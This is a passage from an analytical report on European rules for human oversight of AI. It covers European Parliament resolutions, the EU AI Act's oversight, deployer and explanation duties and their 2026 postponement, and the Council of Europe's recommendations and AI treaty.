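| A ban on weapons that attack without meaningful human control | No EU ban, but the exclusion from the European Defence Fund |
| Only people pass judgment in court | A statement in the AI Act's preamble, which does not bind by itself |
| Authorities tell people about decisions based on AI and let them appeal | Partly law: the AI Act requires notice for many high-risk systems, and the GDPR lets people contest solely automated decisions |
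| A ban on mass social scoring by public authorities | Law under the AI Act, which also covers companies |
| A study of a moratorium on facial recognition | No moratorium, but the AI Act limits live use by the police in public places |

According to the file on the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence* resolution, the Commission sent its formal response on 9 July 2021. By then it had proposed the AI Act, and most of the outcomes in the table come from the negotiations on that law.

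### Who may decide in criminal matters

Lebreton's resolution left out criminal justice because another committee was preparing a separate text on it. The Parliament adopted that text on 6 October 2021, by 377 votes to 248 with 62 abstentions. The Parliament wanted a human to take, and be accountable for, every decision with legal or similar effect in policing and the courts.

This goes further than the law in force then and now. The EU's directive on police data allows national legislators to authorise solely automated decisions if they provide safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention. The Parliament's wording had no such exception. In some countries, for example, speed camera software reads the number plate and issues the fine without anyone looking at the case. A fine surely counts as a decision with legal effect, so under the Parliament's wording an official would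 have to take each one.

Members also warned that officers and judges who rely solely on machine-generated profiles and recommendations cannot make an independent assessment, so they wanted to ban the use of AI to propose judicial decisions. In January the Parliament had still accepted AI as an assistive tool, which could include drafting judgments for judges. The stricter position makes sense if judges tend to sign the drafts they are given, which is an empirical question, but it has a drawback where courts have long backlogs of simple cases.

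The Commission did not propose this ban, and the AI Act instead classifies as high-risk many systems that help judges interpret facts and law. The Act includes narrower versions of other demands. Members opposed police use of past data to predict individual behaviour, while the Act forbids predicting that a person will commit a crime if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits. The word "solely" again leaves room for systems with a person involved. Members also wanted to ban private facial recognition databases, and the Act forbids building them by indiscriminately collecting photographs from the internet or security cameras.

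### Algorithmic management at work

The Parliament's most detailed recent text, the resolution *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (17 December 2025), concerns employers who use software to hire, schedule, monitor, pay or dismiss people. It cites a survey in which 27.4 percent of EU workers received tasks through a computer system. It also cites an OECD survey in which 60 percent of managers thought that such tools improved their own decisions, but 28 percent worried that it was unclear who was accountable when a decision was wrong.

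The annex lists what a law should contain. Under its sixth recommendation, a human being should always take decisions on four matters:

- starting or ending someone's employment
- renewing a contract
- changing pay
- disciplinary action

Each of these decisions should also be open to human review. Article 22 of the GDPR would let an employer with tens of thousands of applicants reject some of them automatically, provided full automation is really necessary. If rejecting an applicant counts as a decision on starting employment, the Parliament's text would require a person to make each of those rejections.

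The recommendations also cover decisions that software only supports. Workers could demand an explanation of any decision on tasks, hours, pay, evaluation or discipline that a system had substantially influenced, and ask for a review if they thought it infringed their rights. Reviewers would need competence, training and the authority to override the system. Members wrote that oversight must not be "merely a formalistic exercise" and named automation bias as a risk. An employer who found a violation would have to compensate the worker and, if appropriate, change the system or stop using it.

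The European Parliament adopted the resolution by 451 votes to 45, with 153 abstentions. The abstentions may reflect a dispute over how firmly to ask for a law. According to the law firm blog Inside Privacy, a June 2025 draft had recommended a directive. In November the employment committee called for a law, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs call for new rules on the use of algorithmic management*. Five days before the final vote, in DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint statement on the European Parliament’s INL on AI at work* (2025), employers' organisations urged MEPs to reject the annex containing the recommendations, arguing that the AI Act, the GDPR and labour law already covered the subject.

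The annex survived, but *EU lawmakers send mixed messages on new rules for AI* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that members removed the call for a legislative initiative after opposition led by the centre-right European People's Party. The adopted text is more ambiguous. In it, Parliament still asks the Commission to submit "a proposal" after an impact assessment, and cites an article of the EU treaties under which the EU sets minimum standards for workers by directive. But the annex begins with the words "if the Commission", as though there might be no proposal.

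The Commission's answer of 10 March 2026 was equally ambiguous. According to Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work* (2026), the Commission welcomed the resolution and repeated its commitment to respond to such requests with a legislative act, but made this depend on consultations with employers and unions. It also emphasised enforcing existing rules, with "targeted complementary measures" where necessary. A parliamentary source called the reply "real doublespeak".

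The consultations ended on 28 September, according to Playtech's *Quality Jobs Act și managerul algoritmic* (2026). The planned law, the Quality Jobs Act, was to include a chapter on algorithmic management. At the end of November, Aloisi and De Stefano wrote in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (2026) that the responsible commissioner, Roxana Mînzatu, hoped the Commission would adopt it in early December. It would then still be a proposal that the Parliament and the national governments would have to negotiate.

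### Why the resolutions go further than the laws

The European Parliament's 2017 robotics resolution could call for humans to control intelligent machines "at all times" without defining which machines, which humans or what counts as control, because nobody has to comply with a resolution. A law would have to define these terms, since people would have to follow it and a court might have to decide whether they did. In 2019 the Parliament voted for a regulation that requires new cars to brake by themselves when a crash is imminent. The driver can override the brakes but has perhaps a second to do so, and it would be odd to call this control at all times. A law that used the resolution's wording might have hindered a device that saves lives.

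The Parliament also needs nobody else's agreement to pass a resolution, whereas to pass a law it has to reach a deal with the national governments in the Council. When the two sides negotiated the AI Act, the rules on police use of live facial recognition became weaker. The Parliament had voted for a complete ban in June 2023, but accepted exceptions, such as searches for missing persons and terrorist suspects, because the governments insisted on them. The difference between resolutions and laws is greatest for weapons, where the Parliament can demand a total ban knowing that it will have no part in the decision.

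Members seem to choose their words more carefully as a law comes closer. They put electronic persons last in a list of options for study and left them out of the annex. In the dispute over algorithmic management, the text changed from a directive to "a proposal" while business groups lobbied against it. The resolution would bind no employer, but both sides knew that the Commission was preparing a law and might use the annex as a starting point. This suggests that resolutions are worded strongly partly because their supporters expect little to follow from them. That would not be a fair reading of every resolution, since the bans on social scoring and on certain facial recognition databases became law.

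Binding texts can also be strict if they are narrow. Under the EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024, a human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or close the account of someone who works through an app. This would have covered the Uber drivers in Amsterdam. The rule is worded about as firmly as the Parliament's demand of 2025, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, according to Capital's *Curierii și șoferii care lucrează prin aplicații sunt vizați de noi reguli* (2026). The rule does not apply to a warehouse worker whose employer dismisses her on the basis of the same kind of software.

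## The European Commission's guidelines and the EU AI Act

The European Commission's work on AI turned human oversight from an ethical recommendation in the 2019 guidelines into a legal requirement for certain products in the AI Act of 2024. Companies will not have to comply until the end of 2027 at the earliest, because the EU postponed the oversight rules shortly before they were due to apply.

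### From ethics to product law

In June 2018 the Commission appointed 52 experts from universities, companies and civil society to advise it on AI. Their ethics guidelines of April 2019 list seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The first is "human agency and oversight", though the experts considered all seven equally important.

The Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI call for people to have the knowledge and tools to understand AI systems and, where possible, to challenge them. The guidelines describe three forms of oversight, with a person in the loop, on the loop or in command. They do not recommend the strictest form for every system, because it is often neither possible nor desirable for a person to intervene in every decision. The less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. For example, a bank whose software blocks card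 payments within a second cannot have an analyst approve each block, so it should test the software more thoroughly before using it.

The Commission's White Paper of February 2020 listed four forms that oversight could take, with examples:

- A person reviews the output before it takes effect. For instance, only a human might reject an application for social security benefits.
- The output takes effect at once, but a person can review it afterwards. Software might reject a credit card application on these terms.
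- A person monitors the system and can intervene or switch it off in real time, as with a stop button in a driverless car.
- The designers build limits into the system, so that the car stops operating when poor visibility makes its sensors unreliable.

In its credit card example, the White Paper accepted that software could refuse an applicant before anyone had looked at her case. It also counted built-in limits as oversight, although they do not require anyone to be watching, so it used the word more broadly than most people would. The Commission planned to make oversight compulsory only for high-risk uses, which would always include recruitment.

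The proposal for the AI Act, published in April 2021, kept the restriction to high-risk uses but dropped the four forms. In the White Paper's example, a human had to make any decision to reject a benefits claim, whereas the proposal required only that software assessing claims be built so that a person could oversee it.

This follows from the kind of law the Commission chose. It based the proposal mainly on the EU's power to regulate the internal market, and modelled it on the rules for products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Under these rules, a manufacturer must show that a product meets certain requirements before selling it. Such rules are well suited to setting what a machine must let its user do, but less suited to setting who makes the decisions in a welfare office.

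The proposal would have required overseers to "fully understand" a system's capacities and limitations, which is difficult with a neural network that its own developers do not fully understand. After negotiations between the Parliament and the governments, the final text requires overseers to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations. The negotiators also added a duty to assign competent people as overseers and a right to an explanation. The Parliament adopted the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions (Kowalczewska, 2024, *Human oversight and risk-based approach to artificial intelligence*). It entered into force on 1 August 2024.

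The preamble of the Act, in the text the Council of the EU published in May 2024, refers to the experts' seven principles, states that they are not binding, and describes AI as "a tool that serves people". The Act turns the oversight half of the first principle into a design requirement, and the agency half appears mainly as a prohibition. Since February 2025, nobody may sell or use AI that manipulates or deceives people so as to materially distort their behaviour, if this causes them significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

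### What the provider must build in

The Act distinguishes between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses the system in the course of its work. In the loan case, the credit agency would be the provider of the scoring software, and the bank would be a deployer if it ran the software itself. Credit scoring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the oversight rules cover it.

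The Act's main rule on human oversight is Article 14, whose current wording appears in *Article 14*, a page of the European Commission's online guide to the Act. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. It must cover risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as from intended use.

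A provider can do this in two ways, or combine them. It can build measures into the system where technically feasible. The preamble gives the example of operating limits that the system cannot override. It can also specify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as having a second employee check a sample of the results. In both cases the measures must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use.

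The provider must supply the system in such a way that the overseer is able to do five things. For the clerk with the woman's file, they would mean roughly the following:

- He understands the system's relevant capacities and limits and can monitor how it works, so he notices if everyone's scores suddenly drop one morning.
- He remains aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output.
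- He can interpret the output correctly, for example by seeing which entries brought her score down to 37.
- He can decide not to use the system in a particular case, or can disregard, override or reverse its output, and lend to her anyway.
- He can intervene in the system or stop it, with a button or a similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state. New applications might then wait in a queue for staff.

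The words "as appropriate and proportionate" qualify all five, so a provider can offer less where it judges the risk smaller.

The provision on automation bias is the weakest of the five, because it requires only that the overseer be enabled to remain aware of the tendency. A clerk can know that people trust scores too much and still follow every score, especially if he has forty files an hour to get through. But it would be hard to write a product rule that makes anyone resist a machine's advice. The EDPS's *TechDispatch 2/2025* (2025) warns that adding a person to a decision process does not by itself improve outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability for the system's decisions. The Commission's own researchers have since run experiments on how well overseers correct biased recommendations.

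Kowalczewska summarises two further criticisms. Critics say that Article 14 gives providers a procedure but little guidance on what makes oversight effective, and that providers have too much freedom to decide when oversight applies. Kowalczewska herself calls the rule a commendable but preliminary step. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* similarly argues that neither law adequately addresses the quality of human oversight.

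Article 14's vagueness is partly defensible, because the article has to cover surgical robots, exam-marking software and credit scores, and a single detailed test would fit some of them badly. Legislators could still have required evidence that oversight works, such as a measurement of how many planted errors a typical overseer catches, but Article 14 requires none. For most of the listed uses, providers assess their own compliance, and no outside body checks the assessment before the system goes on sale.

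### Two people for a face match

The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, by comparing features such as their faces with a database. The rule does not cover software that only confirms that someone is who they claim to be, such as face recognition for unlocking a phone.

A deployer may not act on a match from such a system until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. To make compliance easier, the preamble allows the two to belong to different organisations, or one of them to be the system's operator. It may be enough for the system to log their confirmations automatically.

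The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police and border authorities are likely to be the main users of this technology, because the GDPR restricts what private companies may do with biometric data. A shop that was allowed to search for known shoplifters would need two people to check each match, while a police force might need only one, even though its mistakes can lead to an arrest. To explain the exception, the preamble refers only to the "specificities" of these areas. The best argument for it is probably that waiting for a second person could take too long, for example when an officer working alone at night receives a match for a missing child.

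A police force cannot exempt itself, however, because the exception has to come from a law. The Act also sets minimum rules for police searches of recorded footage. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, another page of the guide, officers may not take a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based solely on the output of such a search. They must also request authorisation within 48 hours from a court, or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to court review, unless they are using the search to first identify a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence.

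### The deployer's staff

Under Article 26, deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers remain free to organise their own staff and resources.

The Act's duty to provide "necessary support" could help a clerk with too many files. He may know how the scores work and have the authority to ignore them, but he cannot use either without time. Time could reasonably count as "necessary support", though the Act does not say so. A regulator that wanted to penalise a bank as a warning to others would have to argue that forty files an hour breaches a duty that does not mention workload.

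Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. They must keep any system logs they control for at least six months. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, written by an adviser to deployers for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports repeated encounters with companies that think these duties are the vendor's job.

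A provider that breaches Article 14 or a deployer that breaches Article 26 risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. The GDPR sets higher maximums for a breach of its Article 22. Each member state decides to what extent it fines its public authorities, so a welfare office might face no fine.

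The Act places duties on the provider and the deployer but none on the clerk himself, and it sets no penalty for an overseer who approves everything without looking. The bank can discipline him, but the authorities would treat his inattention as evidence that the bank chose, trained or supported him badly. This seems sensible, because employers decide how much time and information an overseer gets.

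### Explanations and judges

The European Commission's *Article 86* sets out a person's right to ask a deployer for clear and meaningful explanations of a decision it took about them on the basis of a listed high-risk system's output. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

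Unlike the GDPR's right to an explanation, Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that are not fully automated. An applicant could therefore ask what part an algorithm's score played even if a clerk had read the whole file.

Article 86 only applies where EU law does not already provide the same right. According to a contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, its practical effect is likely to be limited because of the overlap with the GDPR's right. The SCHUFA judgment narrowed Article 86's scope further by bringing scores that largely determine the outcome under the GDPR. This leaves Article 86 with cases where the software had a real but not decisive influence. There are probably many of these, and it is also easier for companies to claim that a decision was one of them.

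BEUC, the European umbrella group for consumer associations, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanations must enable people to challenge AI decisions effectively. Article 86 itself does not state this purpose. The Act's list of breaches that carry a fine also leaves out the article, so the penalty for refusing an explanation depends mostly on national law.

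The preamble treats courts separately, permitting AI tools that support judges but adding that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". The binding part of the Act only classes such tools as high-risk, and this excludes those used for administrative work, such as removing names from judgments. A member state that let software decide small claims would go against the preamble, but anyone challenging it would need another legal basis, such as the right to a fair trial or Article 22 of the GDPR.

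A court that uses a high-risk system is a deployer and has to appoint overseers. *Judges-in-the-loop?* points out that courts may give this task to the judges who use the system, since they already review each output and decide whether to defer to it. These judges have the authority to oversee the system but may lack the competence, because they are trained in law, and understanding why a program ranked one precedent above another may require some statistics. The court's administration has to provide them with training and support.

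### A recruitment filter

The European Commission illustrates the two roles with a company that develops a tool for screening CVs and a bank that uses it. Suppose the bank advertises 40 traineeships and receives 3,000 applications. The software ranks them, and the bank invites the top 200 to an interview.

The tool is high-risk because the Act lists systems for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. The Act exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, these include software that performs a narrow procedural task or improves the result of work a person has already done. A program that converts CVs into a standard format might qualify. But a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, and ranking applicants by their likely performance is profiling.

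The software company therefore has to design the tool so that people can oversee it. The tool might show recruiters the main factors behind each rank, warn them when an unusual CV makes the rank unreliable, and let them move a candidate up. The company also has to describe the tool's limits in the instructions, assess whether the tool meets the requirements, and register it in an EU database before selling it.

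The bank has to choose recruiters who understand the tool and have the authority to overrule it. It must tell applicants that it uses the tool. If employees apply as well, it must inform them and their representatives beforehand. It must also monitor the tool, but it can meet this duty by following the internal governance rules that already apply to banks. A retailer with the same software would have to set up its own monitoring.

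The Act does not require anyone to open the 2,800 applications that the software ranked too low. The recruiters can override the ranking, as the Act requires, but nothing obliges them to do so. Article 22 of the GDPR governs whether the bank may reject these people without looking at their files, and the answer depends partly on whether the number of applications makes full automation necessary. That is less clear with 3,000 applications than with tens of thousands.

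The applicant ranked 1,450th can ask for an explanation. If the bank replied that it used a ranking tool and interviewed the first 200, it would describe the role of the system but hardly the main elements of the decision, because she would still not know why she ranked 1,450th. If the software marked her down for a two-year gap in her CV, the bank should probably tell her, and she could reply that she was caring for a parent.

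The bank's duties change considerably if it has its recruiters paste the CVs into a general chatbot instead of using the specialised tool. According to the preamble, someone who changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's role. The bank would then have to meet the design requirements of Article 14 for a chatbot that it did not build. The chatbot's developer normally has to help with documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. Many employers probably do not know that using a chatbot in this way can give them a provider's duties.

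### Where the Act does not reach

The oversight rules cover only high-risk systems, which come in two groups. The first is products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, and their safety components. The second is systems with listed uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

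The list's boundaries can seem arbitrary. It includes software that prices life or health insurance but not car insurance, and systems that assess creditworthiness but not those that detect financial fraud. A bank that freezes a customer's account because of a false fraud alert therefore has no oversight duties under the Act, though the GDPR may still protect the customer.

Within these limits, the Act generally lets a high-risk system decide by itself as long as someone can understand, override and stop it. Of the three positions, the provider can usually settle for a person on the loop. The claim that a person should decide remains in Article 22 of the GDPR, the rules on biometric matches and the preamble's sentence about judges. However, the Act lets the EU and its member states keep or adopt rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers, under a provision reproduced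 in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new texts. This leaves room for the law on algorithmic management that the Parliament has requested.

The Act also does not apply to AI systems placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The 2021 proposal excluded only systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes", as quoted in *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022), a paper from ECNL, a centre for non-profit law in The Hague. Negotiators later added the exclusion for national security and settled its wording in the last stages of the negotiations, according to an article on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog.

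The AI Act's preamble gives two reasons for excluding military and national security uses. National security is the sole responsibility of the member states under the EU treaties, and international law is a more appropriate framework for the use of lethal force. The second reason assumes that international law addresses autonomous weapons, although states have not agreed on a treaty about them. Kowalczewska finds similar ideas about oversight in the civilian and military debates, but notes that the military debate concentrates on commanders, who use the system, rather than on providers.

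Whether the Act applies depends largely on who uses a system and for what. If a company sells drone software to an army and the police later use it to watch demonstrations, the police have to make sure that it complies with the Act. If an intelligence service buys a program made for the police, the Act does not apply to that use, but the company keeps its duties for its civilian customers.

National security is harder to separate from public security. Police who watch for terrorist attacks could claim to be protecting both, and if they convince the courts that the purpose is exclusively national security, they can avoid the Act's oversight rules entirely. According to the Verfassungsblog article, this is likely to create legal uncertainty, though other laws or a future court ruling might limit the exception's effect.

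### The postponement of 2026

The oversight rules were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until it had confirmed that standards and other support were available, or until fixed dates at the latest. The Parliament and the governments made those fixed dates the start dates instead. Their amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

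| Rules | Original date | Date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk requirements and duties for the listed uses, including recruitment and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| The same for AI in products under EU safety law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |

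The amendment left the wording of Article 14 unchanged but moved machinery out of the group of products to which the high-risk requirements, including oversight, apply directly. The Commission must write corresponding rules into machinery law by August 2028. For other products, such as medical devices, it can limit the oversight requirement where existing safety law protects people equally well.

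The amendment also softens a general duty on staff training. Companies previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that employees who work with AI knew enough about it. Now they have to take measures to support that knowledge but need not guarantee any particular level. The stricter duty to give overseers of high-risk systems the necessary training remains, but the amendment postpones it.

The main argument for the delay is that standards are missing. In European product law, standards bodies translate general requirements into technical specifications, and a product that follows them is presumed to comply. In 2023 the Commission asked the two main bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on ten topics, including human oversight, by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and the first draft to reach public comment, in October 2025, was about quality management. The amendment of July 2026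 still cites delays in the standards and in setting up national authorities as reasons for postponement.

Without a standard, each provider has to work out what it means for people to be able to oversee a system "effectively". One company might spend a year testing its interface on recruiters while another adds a stop button and a paragraph of instructions, and neither would know whether the authorities would accept its solution. The European Parliament and Council argue that keeping the original date would have raised costs without justification, and that timely guidance makes countries less likely to apply the rules differently.

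The Commission must also write guidelines on the high-risk requirements, including oversight. The amendment extends this task to the deployer's duties in Article 26, so the Commission could use the guidelines to specify how much time an overseer needs. The law sets no deadline for these guidelines and only urges the Commission to have its support measures ready "in due time". Kowalczewska reports the view that lawmakers charged with protecting fundamental rights should provide such guidance themselves. This concern reasonably applies to standards too, because private bodies produce them and industry experts do much of the drafting.

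In their joint opinion of 20 January 2026, the EU's data protection regulators, the EDPB and EDPS, expressed concern about postponing core rules for high-risk systems and suggested keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency. The suggestion is reasonable because a bank doesn't need a standard to tell applicants that it uses a ranking tool or to train its recruiters, though a software company may need one to design an interface. The amendment nevertheless postponed these simple duties along with the difficult ones. Deployers depend on the provider's instructions for monitoring, but much less for notifying applicants.

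Article 86, the right to an explanation, kept its original date of August 2026, which *Enlightenment 4.0* (Sozialministerium, 2025), a consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry, had already announced. It is doubtful whether anyone can use the right yet, because it covers only high-risk systems and the provision that classifies the listed uses as high-risk applies from December 2027. A bank could argue that until then no credit score is legally high-risk, so the article does not require it to explain one. The GDPR's right to an explanation is unaffected.

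The delay also has a lasting effect because the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates only if their design later changes significantly. According to the amendment's preamble, whether a system was already on the market depends on when the provider sold the first unit of that type and model. A software company that launches a recruitment filter in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same version to new customers for years without meeting the oversight requirements. Each month of delay lets more products qualify for this exemption, which gives companies a reason to leave them unchanged.

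Updates will end the exemption for many products, since companies rarely leave software unchanged for long, but there may be disputes over whether retraining a model on new CVs changes its design. Public authorities, such as a welfare office that bought its software in 2024, have until August 2030 to comply even if the software has not changed.

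## The Council of Europe's recommendations and AI treaty

The Council of Europe exists to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so its texts on AI start from the person affected, whereas the EU's AI Act starts from the product. Between 2017 and 2023 its bodies adopted several non-binding texts on algorithms. The treaty it opened for signature in 2024 would be the first on AI to legally bind states, but it has not yet entered into force.

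The non-binding texts also address how algorithms can influence what a person chooses even when she makes the decision herself, a problem that the rules on automated decisions largely leave aside.

### Machines under human control

In April 2017, the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly adopted Recommendation 2102 on technological convergence, the merging of biotechnology, computing and the sciences of the mind. The Assembly asked the Committee of Ministers to prepare guidelines on several matters, including the principle that every machine should remain under human control, so that people can withdraw any power they have given it.

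Unlike the supporters of electronic persons, the Assembly held that a human being is responsible whatever the circumstances. Those who create, own or manage a system cannot excuse themselves by saying that it decided independently, even if nobody ordered the act that caused the damage. A cyclist knocked down by a delivery robot would therefore not have to make a claim against the robot. The principle does not settle whether she should sue the maker or the owner, or whether she has to prove that one of them made a mistake.

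The Assembly also wanted elderly people and people with disabilities to be able to choose human care over care from a robot. Human oversight would not give them this choice. A patient might still want a nurse even if the robot that lifted them out of bed never made an error that needed correcting.

### Courts and the people who use them

In December 2018 the European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice adopted an ethical charter on AI in judicial systems. The commission is a Council of Europe body of experts from the member states, separate from the EU's European Commission. One of the charter's five principles, "under user control", concerns human agency. The other four concern fundamental rights, discrimination, security and transparency.

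The users include judges and the people whose cases they hear. Judges should be able to go back at any time to the decisions and data behind a result, and to depart from it because of the particular features of a case. A litigant should be told in clear language whether a solution the software proposes is binding, what other options there are, and that she can take legal advice and go to court. If AI has already processed her case, she should be told and be able to object, so that a court hears the case directly.

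The experts were sceptical of software that predicts judgments. They described a 2017 trial at the courts of appeal in Rennes and Douai, where judges concluded that such a program added nothing to their work, partly because it treated words that often occur in judgments as the reasons for them. In an appendix, the experts encouraged the use of AI to search case law but expressed the strongest reservations about profiling defendants in criminal trials.

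In October 2021, the European Parliament wanted to ban AI that proposes judicial decisions. The charter is less strict and lets software propose a solution as long as the judge is free to depart from it. How free she is depends on the court. If she has to justify every departure in writing but can accept a proposal with a click, she will probably depart less often than she should.

### Influence on choices

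On 13 February 2019 the Committee of Ministers adopted a declaration on manipulation by algorithms. The committee warned that machine learning can predict people's choices and influence their emotions and thoughts, sometimes without their noticing. It saw a threat to "cognitive autonomy", which includes people's right to form opinions and make decisions independently of automated systems.

Suppose a lender's app detects that a woman tends to borrow late at night in the last week of the month, and offers her a loan at that time. She reads the terms and accepts. All three claims that official texts make about human decisions hold: no machine decided for her, the lender is responsible for the contract, and the law applies to the lender. Yet the app may have influenced her choice more than a credit score would have. She would usually have no case under Article 22 of the GDPR unless the lender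 knew she was in financial trouble.

The governments called for a public debate on where persuasion becomes manipulation, but did not define the boundary. They offered some indications of manipulation, such as influence that people cannot perceive, that exploits their weaknesses, or that encroaches on the independence of their decisions. The lender's offer probably exploits a weakness, but so does a supermarket that puts sweets next to the till. The governments also suggested that states consider protection beyond the rules on personal data. This makes sense because a company can exploit a pattern it has found in other people's behaviour while knowing little about the person it targets.

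On 8 April 2020 the Committee of Ministers addressed states' duties in CM/Rec(2020)1, its recommendation on the human rights impacts of algorithmic systems. The recommendation covers systems that select, prioritise and recommend as well as those that decide, so it applies to both news feeds and credit scores. It includes guidelines for governments and a separate set for companies.

One of the guidelines covers experiments on users, such as a platform showing half its users angrier posts to find out whether they stay longer. Under the recommendation, states should ensure that nobody runs an experiment that could significantly affect human rights without first assessing those effects and obtaining participants' informed consent. States should also prohibit experiments designed to deceive or exploit people.

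The guideline on contesting decisions goes further than the GDPR, which guarantees human intervention only where a decision was solely automated. Under the guideline, affected people should get a hearing, a thorough review and the possibility of a non-automated decision, and they cannot waive this right. The governments would also apply these protections to private companies, but an applicant could not enforce a recommendation against a bank.

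### The Assembly on weapons

In 2020 the Parliamentary Assembly adopted texts on AI in seven areas, including policing, health care and brain-computer interfaces. In January 2023 it adopted Resolution 2485 on autonomous weapons. The Council of Europe's founding statute excludes national defence from its work, but the Assembly approached the subject through the right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights.

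The Assembly supported a two-tier approach, in which states would ban lethal autonomous weapons that operate entirely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate the others. This avoids the contradiction in the European Parliament's resolutions on such weapons. However, the ban would be narrow, since few armies would openly seek a weapon outside their own chain of command. The amount of human control required for the other weapons would therefore matter more, and the expert group in Geneva has argued about that for years.

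### How the treaty came about

The Committee of Ministers set up a committee in 2019 to examine whether a treaty on AI was feasible. In December 2020 the feasibility committee compared two forms of treaty, according to Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). An ordinary convention would impose concrete obligations and give rights to individuals and companies, while a framework convention, a form the Council of Europe rarely uses, would set out broad principles and leave states considerable discretion over how to implement them. The committee thought a framework convention would avoid detailed duties that might be premature and rigid rules that could obstruct innovation, and that more states would agree to be bound by it.

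The member states, the EU and eleven other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, then negotiated the text in a second committee. Representatives of 68 civil society and industry groups observed, but the negotiators settled contentious points in confidential drafting meetings. The Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty, known for short as the Framework Convention on AI, on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September.

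Human agency lost prominence during the negotiations. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023) included "human agency and oversight" as an option for the preamble, and its first article listed respect for human dignity and individual autonomy among the treaty's aims. The first article of the final text (Council of Europe, 2024) mentions only human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Autonomy appears in the preamble and in Article 7, but the terms "human agency" and "human oversight" do not appear.

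Both terms do appear in the explanatory report, which the Council of Europe (2024) published with the treaty. The report helps readers understand the treaty but, by its own description, is not an authoritative interpretation. This matters because most of what the drafters wrote about people reviewing machines is in the report.

### The duties that concern agency

Nearly every provision in the treaty begins with "each Party shall", and many continue with "adopt or maintain measures", so a state that already has suitable laws can keep them. The duties concern "activities within the lifecycle" of AI systems, from planning and design to retirement, so they regulate what people and organisations do with AI rather than the AI itself.

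Article 7 requires measures to respect human dignity and individual autonomy. The explanatory report defines autonomy as people's capacity for self-determination, meaning their ability to make choices and decisions without coercion and to live their lives freely. For AI, this requires that people have control over its use and impact in their lives. Activities involving AI should not reduce people to data points, which is also Murray's objection to algorithmic decisions. Nor should anyone present AI systems as human-like in ways that interfere with human dignity.

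The drafters explain that they included autonomy partly because AI systems can imitate and manipulate, which was also the concern of the 2019 declaration. Article 5 also requires states to seek to protect people's ability to form opinions freely. In their comments on that article, the drafters define agency as the capacity to form an opinion and act on it, and influence as the capacity to affect decisions that others make on one's behalf. A voter who believes a fabricated video may lose some of her agency but none of her influence, because her vote still counts as much as anyone else's.

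Article 8 of the treaty requires "adequate transparency and oversight requirements". Oversight here includes audits, ethical guidelines, supervisory authorities and public consultations, whereas the AI Act has a rule on people who can override a system. The drafters only encourage states to include human oversight. A government could therefore meet the duty by having an authority audit its benefits software once a year, even if no official ever looked at an individual claim.

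Article 9 of the treaty requires accountability and responsibility for adverse impacts. Those responsible for activities involving AI must be answerable, and it should be possible to trace decisions back to specific individuals or entities. The treaty leaves it to national law whether an injured person sues the maker or the owner of an AI system, and whether either must pay compensation without being at fault.

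Article 14 of the treaty concerns remedies for human rights violations. States must ensure that the people affected receive enough information to contest decisions that an AI system made or "substantially informed", and that they can complain to an authority. Unlike the GDPR's right to an explanation, Article 14 could therefore help an applicant whose case was decided by a clerk who read both her file and her score.

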